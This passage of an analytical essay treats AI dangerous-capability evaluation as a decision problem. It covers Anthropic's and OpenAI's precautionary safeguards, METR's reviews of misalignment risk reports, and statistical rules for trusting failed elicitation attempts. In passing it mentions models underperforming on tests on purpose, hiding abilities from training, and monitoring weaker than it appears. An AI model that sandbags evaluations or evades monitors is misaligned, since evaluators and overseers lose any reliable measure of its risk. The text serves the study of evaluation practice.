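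Stewart leaves open whether Peterson's theorems matter to people who don't regard the precautionary principle as a formal decision rule. AI companies' policies are closer to the procedural reading, because they assign a burden of proof and attach safeguards to it. Their difficulties have therefore come more from the burden of proof than from the theorems.

### Rule-out decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

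Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic followed until early 2026, a model needed stronger protections if it reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having determined whether the model needed them. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

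The new protections were narrow. Separate programs called classifiers monitored prompts and answers in real time and blocked content that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get around the safeguards. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to slow any theft of the model's weights. It reported that tests before deployment suggested the classifiers substantially reduced successful jailbreaks and moderately increased the computing needed. It expected people to find new jailbreaks, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

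Anthropic also ruled out the need for protections beyond ASL-3. That conclusion depends on an upper limit on ability that lies above the first threshold. An evaluator who can only certify or refuse has no use for such a limit, but a company with graded safeguards can use it to decide which grade is enough. A strict worst-case evaluator with no credible limit at any level could not have stopped at ASL-3.

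OpenAI made similar decisions in 2025 under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, could do this. It still treated the system as High as a precaution and activated the corresponding safeguards. It did the same for gpt-5-thinking, with almost the same explanation. Both companies responded to doubt by adding safeguards and releasing their models.

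That approach was harder to apply to the automation of AI research. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold concerned a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to present an affirmative case that it had identified and mitigated the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

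Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, a safety margin somewhat like the toxicologists' factor of 100. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions.

### From ruling out danger to reporting risk

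Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after the statement about Opus 4.6. It explained that fixed capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

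Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had responded by applying safeguards, which it could do alone and at reasonable cost. But its uncertainty was a weak argument for getting governments and other companies to act, so a precautionary rule can commit the company that adopts it without giving others a reason to follow.

The higher safety levels posed a greater problem. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and now thought that some of the protections it had in mind might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided this would defeat their purpose. The new policy instead separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends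 for the whole industry. It also commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

In a risk report, a developer judges how large the overall risk is instead of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Reviewers can accept that judgement without an upper limit on ability, but they still need evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report put the risk of catastrophe from models automating research at "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

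The next month METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to give one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on signs that the model was roughly in line with past trends, and on a little further evidence from the company.

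Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) addresses misalignment, the danger that models pursue harmful goals of their own, by first claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that those capabilities are stronger than the company believes and that they might change suddenly with scale. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated, so they could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

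In METR's October assessment of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or on training meant to make the models behave well. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

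That doubt about the methods limits what can be concluded from a reassuring result. If a method has a one-in-five chance of detecting a higher risk and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers a 10% probability of higher risk only to about 8.2%. Most of the confidence must then come from elsewhere, and for METR it came from a judgement about what the models could do. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change while the company reviewed their work.

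In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly divided verdict. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's extensive access to confidential data did not settle whether they had. As its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

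### Safeguards at one threshold and at the next

There is a good case for the 2025 decisions. The safeguards were affordable, they covered a narrow range of requests, and the companies could still release their models. If the classifiers proved unnecessary, users would have lost little. The companies did not have to agree on a probability of danger or wait for studies that might finish only after the next model was out.

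However, this protection depends on the safeguards, and a company can overestimate how well they work. According to the blogger's summary of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company belatedly discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. In the numerical model, refusal becomes the better choice if the safeguards' effectiveness falls from 95% to 30%.

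A company also cannot keep answering doubt with more safeguards indefinitely. Each time it fails to rule out one threshold, it has to rule out the next one up to show that its protections are sufficient. At the top there are no stronger safeguards to add, so the company must either refuse to release the model or release it without having ruled out the danger. A defender of the old policy could say that a precautionary rule should bind in exactly this situation, and that a company that rewrites the rule as that point approaches loses the protection the rule was meant to give.

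Anthropic's reply that one company cannot meet the highest requirements alone has some merit. Suppose that no useful safeguards exist, the prior probability of danger is 20%, and a rival may release an equivalent model. Suppose also that the harm would be the same whether one company releases or both do. Releasing has an expected loss of 200. Refusing has an expected loss of 100 plus 200 times the chance that the rival releases, so it is worse than releasing if that chance is above one half. But the rival can make the same calculation. If both companies release, the expected loss is 200, whereas an agreement to refuse would have kept each company's loss to 100.

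## Whether a less pessimistic criterion escapes the problem

An evaluator could drop the argument's third premise, that only the worst case counts, but still allow every detection rate above zero. Decisions under minimax regret or Hurwicz's rule, which averages the best and worst cases, are then less extreme, but test results have little or no effect on them. Under smooth ambiguity models, which put weights on the distributions, failed attempts count as evidence again, but someone has to choose the weights.

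### Minimax regret without tests

In the numerical model, the best choice in hindsight is to refuse a dangerous model and certify a safe one, without testing either. Regret, the shortfall from that choice, is therefore 900 for certifying a dangerous model and 100 for refusing a safe one. An evaluator who has no prior and must choose outright will refuse.

The evaluator can do slightly better by choosing at random. If they certify with probability δ, the expected regret is 900δ when the model is dangerous and 100(1 − δ) when it is safe. A higher δ raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

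900δ = 100(1 − δ), which gives δ = 0.1.

In general the probability is R/L and the maximum regret is R(L − R)/L, which is 90 here. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the formula for any choice between two options and notes that the minimax-regret choice is always to randomise when either option could turn out better.

Testing cannot lower the maximum regret if the detection rate may be arbitrarily small. Suppose the evaluator makes n attempts, refuses after any success, and otherwise certifies with probability δ. As the detection rate approaches zero, a dangerous model almost always passes, and the regret approaches 900δ + 0.1n. For a safe model, the regret is 100(1 − δ) + 0.1n. The best δ is still 10%, which gives a maximum regret of 90 + 0.1n. With a hundred attempts, this reaches 100, the same as refusing outright. The evaluator therefore minimizes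 the maximum regret by running no tests and certifying one model in ten at random.

In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) acknowledges that the worst cases behind such results are often implausible, and suggests recalculating the worst case using only the distributions still possible given the data. That doesn't help here, because a thousand failures are possible at every detection rate below 1, so observing them rules out none of those rates.

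### Objections to the lottery

Deciding by lottery whether to release a dangerous technology is hard to defend in public. In Manski's earlier work on medical treatment, δ could be the share of patients who receive a new drug, which spreads the risk. A developer could likewise release a model to a tenth of its users, but this would not necessarily prevent nine tenths of the harm, since one malicious user may be enough to cause it.

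Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, also expect policy makers to dislike randomising, so they look for the minimax-regret rule that randomises least often. They study problems in which even a large sample may not reveal the better option. If the data leave enough doubt, infinitely many rules tie for the lowest maximum regret, and two of them can recommend different actions from the same results.

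*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) points out that a minimax-regret rule can use data as a source of randomness even when the data contain no information. For example, an evaluator with old test records could certify the models whose last run used a number of tokens ending in 7. If that digit is unrelated to danger, the maximum regret is still 90.

Following minimax regret can also mean ignoring good judgement. Savage imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, one would toss a coin to decide whether to take it, although Savage expected his readers to see betting against obsolescence as a sound investment.

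Herman Chernoff raised further objections in 1954, according to lecture slides from cemmap, a British econometrics centre. One well-known difficulty is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the evaluator cannot randomise and refuses to certify the model. The developer then proposes a third option, publishing the model's weights, which would lose 5,000 if the model is dangerous and gain 1,000 if it is safe. That possible gain raises the regret from refusing a safe model to 1,100 and the regret from certifying one to 1,000. Certifying now has the smallest maximum regret, so the evaluator switches to it, even though the weights are not published.

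### Parmigiani and Sadler on the value of tests

Savage's ladder example shows why he thought his charge of ultra-pessimism did not apply to minimax regret. If a sound ladder always passes a free test and a defective one passes once in a million times, using the ladder only after it passes has an expected regret of 0.000009 when it is defective and zero when it is sound. The test is therefore worth using under minimax regret, though it makes no difference under maximin.

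The numerical model gives a similar result when the detection rate is known. With a rate of 0.1 and no prior, a minimax-regret evaluator certifies after 51 failures, or occasionally, at random, after 52. This reduces the maximum regret from 90 to about 5.1.

In *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani (1992) disputed Savage's claim with an example in which minimax regret is ultra-pessimistic and the ordinary minimax rule is not. He also proved that for any payoff table with at least three states of the world, some experiment makes the minimax rule ultra-pessimistic, whether or not the payoffs are expressed as regret.

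Hidden ability is a simple example of this. Suppose the model is safe, dangerous with a detection rate of 0.1, or dangerous in a way the tests never detect. The tests distinguish the first two states very well, but the third fixes the maximum regret at 90, so a minimax-regret evaluator will not run them.

Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, found minimax regret less vulnerable to the objection than Parmigiani had suggested. In some problems, no experiment has any value under the ordinary minimax rule, but an experiment can always be designed that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. In the numerical model, a perfect test of danger would reduce the maximum regret from 90 to the price of the test, so a minimax-regret evaluator would pay up to 90. A maximin evaluator would pay nothing, because the loss if the AI model is dangerous would still be at least 100.

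Sadler added that Bayesians also decline some relevant experiments. A Bayesian with a 50% prior would decline a single attempt with a detection rate of 0.1, because a failure lowers the probability of danger only to 47%, and the Bayesian would refuse whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The same Bayesian would run a long enough series of attempts, but the minimax-regret evaluator with no minimum detection rate declines a series of any length.

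Sadler therefore has the stronger argument about the two criteria in general. Montiel Olea and colleagues take a similar view, judging from a series of favourable results that ultra-pessimism is a greater concern for maximin than for minimax regret in realistic problems. But the experiment that a minimax-regret evaluator would choose to run must have a known chance of exposing the hidden danger, and capability testers have no such experiment.

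Manski cites a result by Jörg Stoye that is closer to the evaluators' position. Suppose doctors choose treatments by a continuous measurement, such as exact blood pressure, and assume nothing about whether patients with similar readings respond similarly. Under the minimax-regret rule, they then ignore the trial data, because no earlier patient had exactly the same reading as the next one. An evaluator who assumes nothing about how tested prompts and tools relate to untried ones has much the same problem.

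### A different standard for regret

So far the comparison has been with someone who knows whether the model is dangerous. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) instead compare a person's conclusions with those of someone who knows only how reliable the data are. They rejected maximin for this problem because a person using it would assume the data are worthless and ignore them.

In the main example, two states are equally likely, and each signal points to the right one with an unknown probability between one half and one. After one signal, the person's probability for the state it favours rises from 50% to 75%, halfway between the 50% that would be right if the signal were worthless and the 100% that would be right if it were perfect. With more data, the worst case shifts to signals that are barely informative. For 10,000 signals, the worst case is a mixture of worthless signals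 and ones that are right about 50.8% of the time. The maximum regret never falls to zero, however large the sample. But if the real signals have a fixed quality above one half, the person eventually learns the truth, though more slowly than someone who knew the quality.

This standard gives the evaluator a reason to test. Suppose the evaluator has a 20% prior that the model is dangerous, and regret is measured against a Bayesian who has the same prior but also knows the detection rate. Refusing at once has a maximum regret of 79.9, and no plan without tests does better. That maximum occurs when a single attempt is certain to expose a dangerous model, because the Bayesian's expected loss is then only 20.1. If the evaluator instead makes up to 100 attempts, refuses after any success, and otherwise certifies with a probability of 43%, the maximum regret falls to about 54, even though every detection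 rate above zero remains possible.

The tests help because the rate might be high, in which case they catch most dangerous models. But a longer run of failures doesn't justify more trust. If attempts were free and the Bayesian saw the same results, the best plan would be to certify with probability 4/9 after one failure or a million, and the maximum regret would stay at about 44. The person in Che and colleagues' example can recognise good data because the signals mostly agree, but an evaluator of a safe model sees only failures, which a useless test would also produce.

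### Hurwicz's rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with weight α on the worst. Certifying at once loses L at worst and nothing at best, so its score is αL. Refusing loses R in both cases, so its score is R. The evaluator therefore certifies if αL is less than R, which here means α is below 0.1, and refuses if α is above 0.1.

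A plan to certify after n failures loses 1,000 + 0.1n at worst and 0.1n at best, so its score is 0.1n worse than certifying at once. Tests make the worst outcome less likely, but the score does not depend on that likelihood. The rule is still degenerate, because an optimistic evaluator certifies every model and a pessimistic one refuses every model.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains a theorem that only the best and worst outcomes can affect a choice if the decision rule meets four conditions. The first is that it doesn't matter which state of the world brings which outcome. The second is that splitting a state into several makes no difference if the options have the same outcomes in each. The other two are about consistency and about preferring options that do better in every state. The post's author finds this result too restrictive.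 A reader commented that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the cases in between.

A later version of the rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected values over a set of distributions, with weight α on the worst. Huang and Yu (2021) apply it to stopping decisions in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*. Suppose the prior is 20% and the detection rate is unrestricted. In the best case the rate is 1 and one attempt is enough, while in the worst case the rate is close to zero and further attempts are useless. If α is below about 0.44, the evaluator makes one attempt and certifies the model unless the attempt succeeds. Otherwise the evaluator refuses without testing. No value of α justifies a second attempt, because it would help only at rates between the two cases, and the rule doesn't count those.

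### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take account of all the cases. The person assigns a weight to each probability distribution they consider relevant, and values an option *f* at

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_P(u(f)))].

The inner average is the option's expected utility under one distribution P. The function φ then transforms that figure, and the outer average combines the results using the weights μ. If φ is a straight line, the person behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, poor results count for more, and the more concave it is, the more cautious the person. For a given set of distributions, maximin is the extreme case, with infinite ambiguity aversion.

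If the evaluator spreads the weights evenly over detection rates from zero to one, a dangerous model's average chance of n failures is again 1/(n + 1), and a 10% prior probability of danger falls to 0.1% after 110 failures. The evaluator has not excluded any rate above zero, but very small rates have too little total weight to keep that probability high.

The failures also change the weights on the possible detection rates. Under the standard updating formula, which *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses, weights that start out equal become a beta distribution, with an average detection rate of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. As testing continues, danger becomes less likely, and any remaining danger becomes harder to find. Both effects reduce the value of another attempt, so testing ends.

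How long it lasts depends on φ. With a 20% prior, an evaluator who is neutral towards ambiguity certifies after 46 failures and has an expected loss of 27.6, only slightly more than the 25.1 when the rate is known to be 0.1. For cautious evaluators, Klibanoff and colleagues' formula for constant aversion, φ(x) = −e^(−ax)/a, gives the following plans if the evaluator makes them in advance:

| Aversion to ambiguity (a) | Best plan |
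|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | Certify after 46 failures |
| 0.02 | Certify after about 84 failures |
| 0.05 | Certify after about 180 failures |
| 0.1 | Refuse without testing |

Moderate caution makes the evaluator test for longer, but strong caution again leads to immediate refusal. In Huang and Yu's investment example, greater aversion to uncertainty always makes people more eager to stop, because stopping ends their exposure to it. In capability testing, only refusal ends that exposure, while certifying leaves the evaluator exposed to whatever the tests missed.

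In *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, Mazzon and Tankov (2024) use the smooth model to decide when to close a coal-fired power plant, as its owner learns from carbon emissions which climate policy scenario is unfolding. They chose this model because investors who plan for the worst scenario may miss good opportunities. But they also thought worst-case rules may suit catastrophic climate risks, and a defender of maximin could say the same about dangerous AI models.

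### Where the weights come from

The obvious objection is that the weights are the prior that the evaluator said nobody could justify. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that people commonly defend ambiguity aversion by arguing that it isn't sensible to act confidently on a made-up prior. The choice of prior greatly changes the number of failures required. If the evaluator spreads the weights evenly over the orders of magnitude from one in a billion to one, getting from 10% to 0.1% takes about 1.1 billion failures instead of 110.

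The best reply is that the smooth model doesn't require confidence in the weights. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest that a person may regard such weights as "less hard" information than the known odds of a lottery. For example, someone might think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but trust that figure less than a 20% chance in a fair draw. The curvature of φ expresses this distrust as extra caution. An evaluator can therefore use a rough judgement about detection rates without treating it as fact, and can state separately how cautious they are.

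The reply answers the charge of overconfidence, but it doesn't show which weights are reasonable. Extra caution cannot correct weights that leave out the true danger, because φ adjusts only the results of distributions with nonzero weight. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves that a Bayesian learner eventually identifies the true distribution if the prior allows for it, so aversion to ambiguity no longer matters. But an evaluator with a limited testing budget may have to decide long before then.

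An evaluator could publish the results under several sets of weights, so that others can see how much the decision depends on them. If the decision is the same under all of them, the choice among them doesn't matter. But this works only if the evaluator leaves some weights out. If the list includes weights concentrated on ever smaller detection rates, the highest probability of danger after any number of failures is again 10%.

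## Limiting the set of probabilities

An evaluator who doesn't want to put weights on the distributions can exclude some of them and apply the worst-case rule to the rest. The natural ones to exclude are those that make a dangerous ability almost impossible to detect. Failed attempts then count as evidence again, but the evaluator has to justify the exclusions with something other than the test results.

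### A minimum detection rate and a maximum prior

Suppose the prior probability of danger π is 10% and the evaluator can defend a minimum detection rate of 0.01. Each failed attempt then takes at least 1% off the odds of danger under every distribution in the set. To bring the worst-case posterior down to a target t, the evaluator needs

n = ln[π(1 − t) / ((1 − π)t)] / −ln(1 − p_min)

failures, rounded up, where p_min is the minimum detection rate. For a target of 0.1%, this comes to 469. With a minimum of 0.001 it comes to 4,708, and it grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero, which is why failures had no effect on the worst case when there was no minimum.

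Even with a minimum detection rate, a maximin evaluator refuses at once if π could be anything up to 1, as in the earlier example with a known rate of 0.1 and no prior.

The evaluator therefore needs an upper limit on π as well. Suppose that π is at most 10% and the detection rate is at least 0.01. The evaluator makes up to n attempts, refuses at the first success and certifies after n failures. A safe model leads to a loss of 0.1n. A dangerous one leads to an expected loss of

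D = 0.1[1 − (1 − p)^n]/p + 100[1 − (1 − p)^n] + 1,000(1 − p)^n.

The first term is the cost of testing, the second comes from refusing models that the tests expose, and the third from certifying models that they miss. For plans of a few hundred attempts, D is larger than the loss from a safe model, and it falls as p rises. The worst case therefore combines the highest prior with the lowest detection rate, and the expected loss there is

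0.09n + 0.1D = 11 + 0.09n + 89 × 0.99^n.

One more attempt adds 0.09 to this total and subtracts 0.89 × 0.99^n. The reduction is larger than the increase until n reaches 228, where the expected loss is 40.5. Certifying or refusing without testing has a worst-case expected loss of 100, so testing cuts the worst case by more than half. No other plan has a lower worst-case expected loss, because a Bayesian who was sure of a 10% prior and a detection rate of 0.01 would also choose 228 attempts.

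The upper limit on π can be quite loose. With the minimum detection rate still at 0.01, the best plans are:

| Highest prior allowed | Best plan | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Certify after 228 failures | 40.5 |
| 20% | Certify after 309 failures | 54.7 |
| 50% | Certify after 447 failures | 82.3 |
| 80% or more | Refuse without testing | 100 |

The rule switches to immediate refusal at about 77%, so an evaluator can have good reason to test even if they accept that danger may be more likely than not.

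The minimum detection rate matters more. With a 10% limit on the prior, testing is not worthwhile if the minimum is below about 1 in 900, because even the first attempt saves less than it costs. An evaluator with a minimum of 1 in 1,000 could reach the 0.1% target in 4,708 attempts but would have no reason to start unless attempts cost much less.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Software engineers have developed this approach much further under the name *conservative Bayesian inference*. An assessor reports the worst posterior that fits their stated beliefs, as in the 2015 analysis of software that may be perfect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to driverless cars, where some failures are likely.

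Their first theorem concerns an unknown failure rate X, the chance that the system fails in any one trial. Before testing, the assessor has confidence θ that X is no higher than an engineering goal ε. They want to know how confident they can be afterwards that X is no higher than some looser bound b. After n trials without a failure, their confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

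The least favourable prior puts all its probability on two failure rates. The probability that the system meets the goal is all placed on a failure rate of exactly ε, where a good system is most likely to fail a trial, so a record with no failures gives the least support for meeting the goal. The rest is placed just above b, where a bad system is most likely to pass. If the system fails some trials, the worst prior still has two points, but their positions depend on the number of failures.

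Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, and it then completes 3,000 trials without a failure. A system at the goal would do this with probability 0.741, and one that fails once in 1,000 trials would do it with probability 0.050. The guaranteed confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 is therefore

0.9 × 0.741 / (0.9 × 0.741 + 0.1 × 0.050),

or about 99.3%.

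The theorem does not support a claim stricter than the goal. If the same assessor wanted to claim a rate below 1 in 20,000, the guaranteed confidence would be zero after any number of clean trials. Their stated beliefs allow a prior under which every good system fails once in 15,000 trials, and the claim is certainly false under that prior. An assessor with no prior confidence in any goal likewise has zero guaranteed confidence, however many clean trials they observe.

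Prior confidence can replace a great deal of testing. Zhao and colleagues use the 2013 rate for American drivers as their comparison, about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A standard statistical test requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

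The same formula shows what failed elicitation attempts can establish. Suppose an evaluator starts out 90% confident that an AI model is safe, meaning that no attempt could ever succeed. After 469 failures, they can be at least 99.9% confident that fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed. This conclusion does not require a minimum detection rate, but the evaluator needs one to call the model safe. If every dangerous model has a detection rate of at least 0.01, a model with a lower rate cannot be dangerous.

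Zhao and colleagues also warn that no single prior is the worst for every question. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 has seen only 100 clean trials. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 implies an expected failure rate of 1.8 in 10,000, but another prior that fits the same beliefs gives 4.9 in 10,000. An assessor who reused the first prior to estimate expected harm could therefore understate it by more than half while believing the estimate was cautious. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake, because the detection rate that leaves the highest probability of danger differs from the one that leads to the most successful misuse after release.

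Caution of this kind requires much more testing when the assessor states few beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* compares it with an ordinary Bayesian analysis that spreads the prior evenly over failure rates from zero to one. The Bayesian needs 4,602 failure-free trials to be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be failure-free. A conservative assessor takes from the same prior only the probabilities of three ranges of failure rate: up to one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Because the assessor leaves the distribution within each range open, the same confidence requires 46,861 failure-free trials.

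With only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. The paper defends this result, which readers may find too conservative, as an accurate consequence of how little the assessor was willing to assert. I find the defence convincing as far as the arithmetic goes.

 It also means that the stated beliefs strongly influence the answer, and the paper calls for more work on when assessors can justify them.

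### Contamination sets and distance balls

An evaluator can limit the probability given to very low detection rates instead of ruling them out. A *contamination set* contains every mixture of one main prior with a small share of any other distribution. For example, the main prior might give a 10% probability of danger with a detection rate of 0.1, and the evaluator might think there is a 1% probability that this prior is wrong in some unknown way.

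In the worst case, the whole 1% belongs to dangerous models that no test would expose. The worst-case posterior starts at 10.9%, falls with each failed attempt, and levels off at 1.1%. It never reaches a target of 0.1%, but it soon falls far below the 10% threshold below which certifying is better than refusing.

A maximin evaluator with this set does test, even without setting a minimum detection rate. The best plan is to certify after 44 failures, which has a worst-case expected loss of 24.8, compared with 100 for refusing at once and 109 for certifying at once. Testing remains worthwhile until the unknown share reaches about 8.6%, above which the evaluator refuses immediately. This repair requires defending a limit on the probability of undetectable danger, which may be easier than showing that such danger is impossible.

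A *distance ball* contains every distribution within a chosen distance of a central one. A common measure of distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For an attempt that either succeeds or fails, this is the difference between the two success rates. If the evaluator's best estimate of the detection rate is 0.01 and the radius is 0.005, the lowest rate in the ball is 0.005. With a 10% prior and no false alarms, lowering the worst-case posterior to 0.1% then takes 940 failed attempts. If the radius is 0.01, as large as the estimate itself, the ball includes a rate of zero, and the worst-case posterior stays at 10%.

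### Justifying the minimum

A mistake about the minimum detection rate can undo the benefit of testing. Suppose the evaluator assumes a minimum of 0.01 but the true rate is 0.001. With a 10% prior, the plan to certify after 228 failures has an expected loss of 104, slightly worse than deciding without testing. With a 20% prior, the plan to certify after 309 failures has an expected loss of 182, compared with 100 for refusing at once.

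When a sample of a model's answers contains no harmful ones, the standard method gives a lower limit of zero for the probability of a harmful answer, so an evaluator who needs a minimum above zero must get it another way. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training rarely reduces this probability to exactly zero, but can make it extremely small. In one of the paper's examples, sampling answers to the same prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where a higher temperature makes the output more random.

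Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a model of how detection depends on a system's level of danger. They describe a set of tests by its sensitivity r(u) at each level u. If K is the model's latent capability and T is the danger threshold, the chance that the tests fail to show that the model is above the threshold is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to K.

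With the earlier threshold of 40 hours and a constant sensitivity of 0.1 per hour, the tests have a 14% chance of missing a model with a latent capability of 60 hours and a 90% chance of missing one at 41 hours. The chance of detection approaches zero as latent capability falls toward the threshold. No positive minimum chance of detection therefore holds for every dangerous model, even when the tests are equally sensitive at every level.

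A safety margin solves this particular problem. If the evaluator refuses any model that shows a capability of 30 hours or more, they have at least a 63% chance of catching each model above 40 hours. They will also refuse some models between 30 and 40 hours that would have been safe to release.

The margin works only if someone knows how sensitive the tests are. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer sensitivities from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. They also expect existing tests to become less informative over time. Tests measure proxies for the abilities that matter, training against visible signs of danger may leave abilities that are harder to see, and a model may underperform on purpose. Although detection can become easier for a while as a model learns to use a skill in more settings, these problems are reasons for caution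 about a minimum estimated from past models.

Developers probably have the best information about their own models, but competition gives them a reason to keep testing short, and they can justify fewer tests by claiming a higher minimum detection rate. A minimum that an outside evaluator can check is therefore more trustworthy than one the developer only asserts.

### Correlated attempts

The calculations so far also assume that attempts are independent. In practice, one fault can spoil every attempt. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or all the runs may end before the model has used enough tokens. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

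Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the probability of a failure depend on whether the previous trial failed. The assessor states a probability φ that the trials are positively correlated, so that failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes. If the software may be entirely free of faults, with prior probability θ, the guaranteed confidence in a failure rate below b rises with clean trials but never passes

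θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ].

The remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the system has a failure rate just above b and that its trials all have the same result. In that case, trials after a first success provide no further evidence.

Suppose the AI evaluator assigns a 90% probability to the model being safe and assumes a minimum detection rate of 0.01. Suppose the evaluator also assigns 5% of the probability of danger, or 0.5% of the total probability, to models on which all attempts succeed or fail together. The worst-case posterior probability of danger then levels off at about 0.55%, so the evaluator can no longer reach 0.1% with 469 failures or any larger number.

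The effect on the decision is smaller. The worst-case expected loss of the plan to certify after 228 failures rises from 40.5 to 44.6, which is still much lower than the loss from deciding without testing. But if attempts on every dangerous model were perfectly correlated, the same plan would have an expected loss of about 122, and the evaluator should not run it. Varying the prompts, tools and testing staff may therefore help more than adding attempts of the same kind.

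If the software cannot be free of faults, a long clean record can eventually reduce confidence, because it starts to look like a sign that the test cases were too easy or that the testers' method for recognising failures was broken. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean trials support 99% confidence in a failure rate below about 1 in 21,000 when the trials are independent. Allowing a 0.35% probability that the trials are positively correlated weakens that bound to 1 in 10.

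This could happen in an AI evaluation if safe models sometimes raised false alarms. Suppose they did so once in 10,000 attempts, and the evaluator ran 100,000 attempts without an alarm. A safe model would produce that record less than once in 20,000 times. If the evaluator had again given a 0.5% probability to danger with perfectly correlated attempts, the worst-case posterior probability of danger would be about 99%. Software assessors can sometimes regain confidence after a few failures, because a mixture of results shows that the trials are not perfectly correlated. That cannot happen in the original numerical model, where the first success proves that the AI is dangerous.

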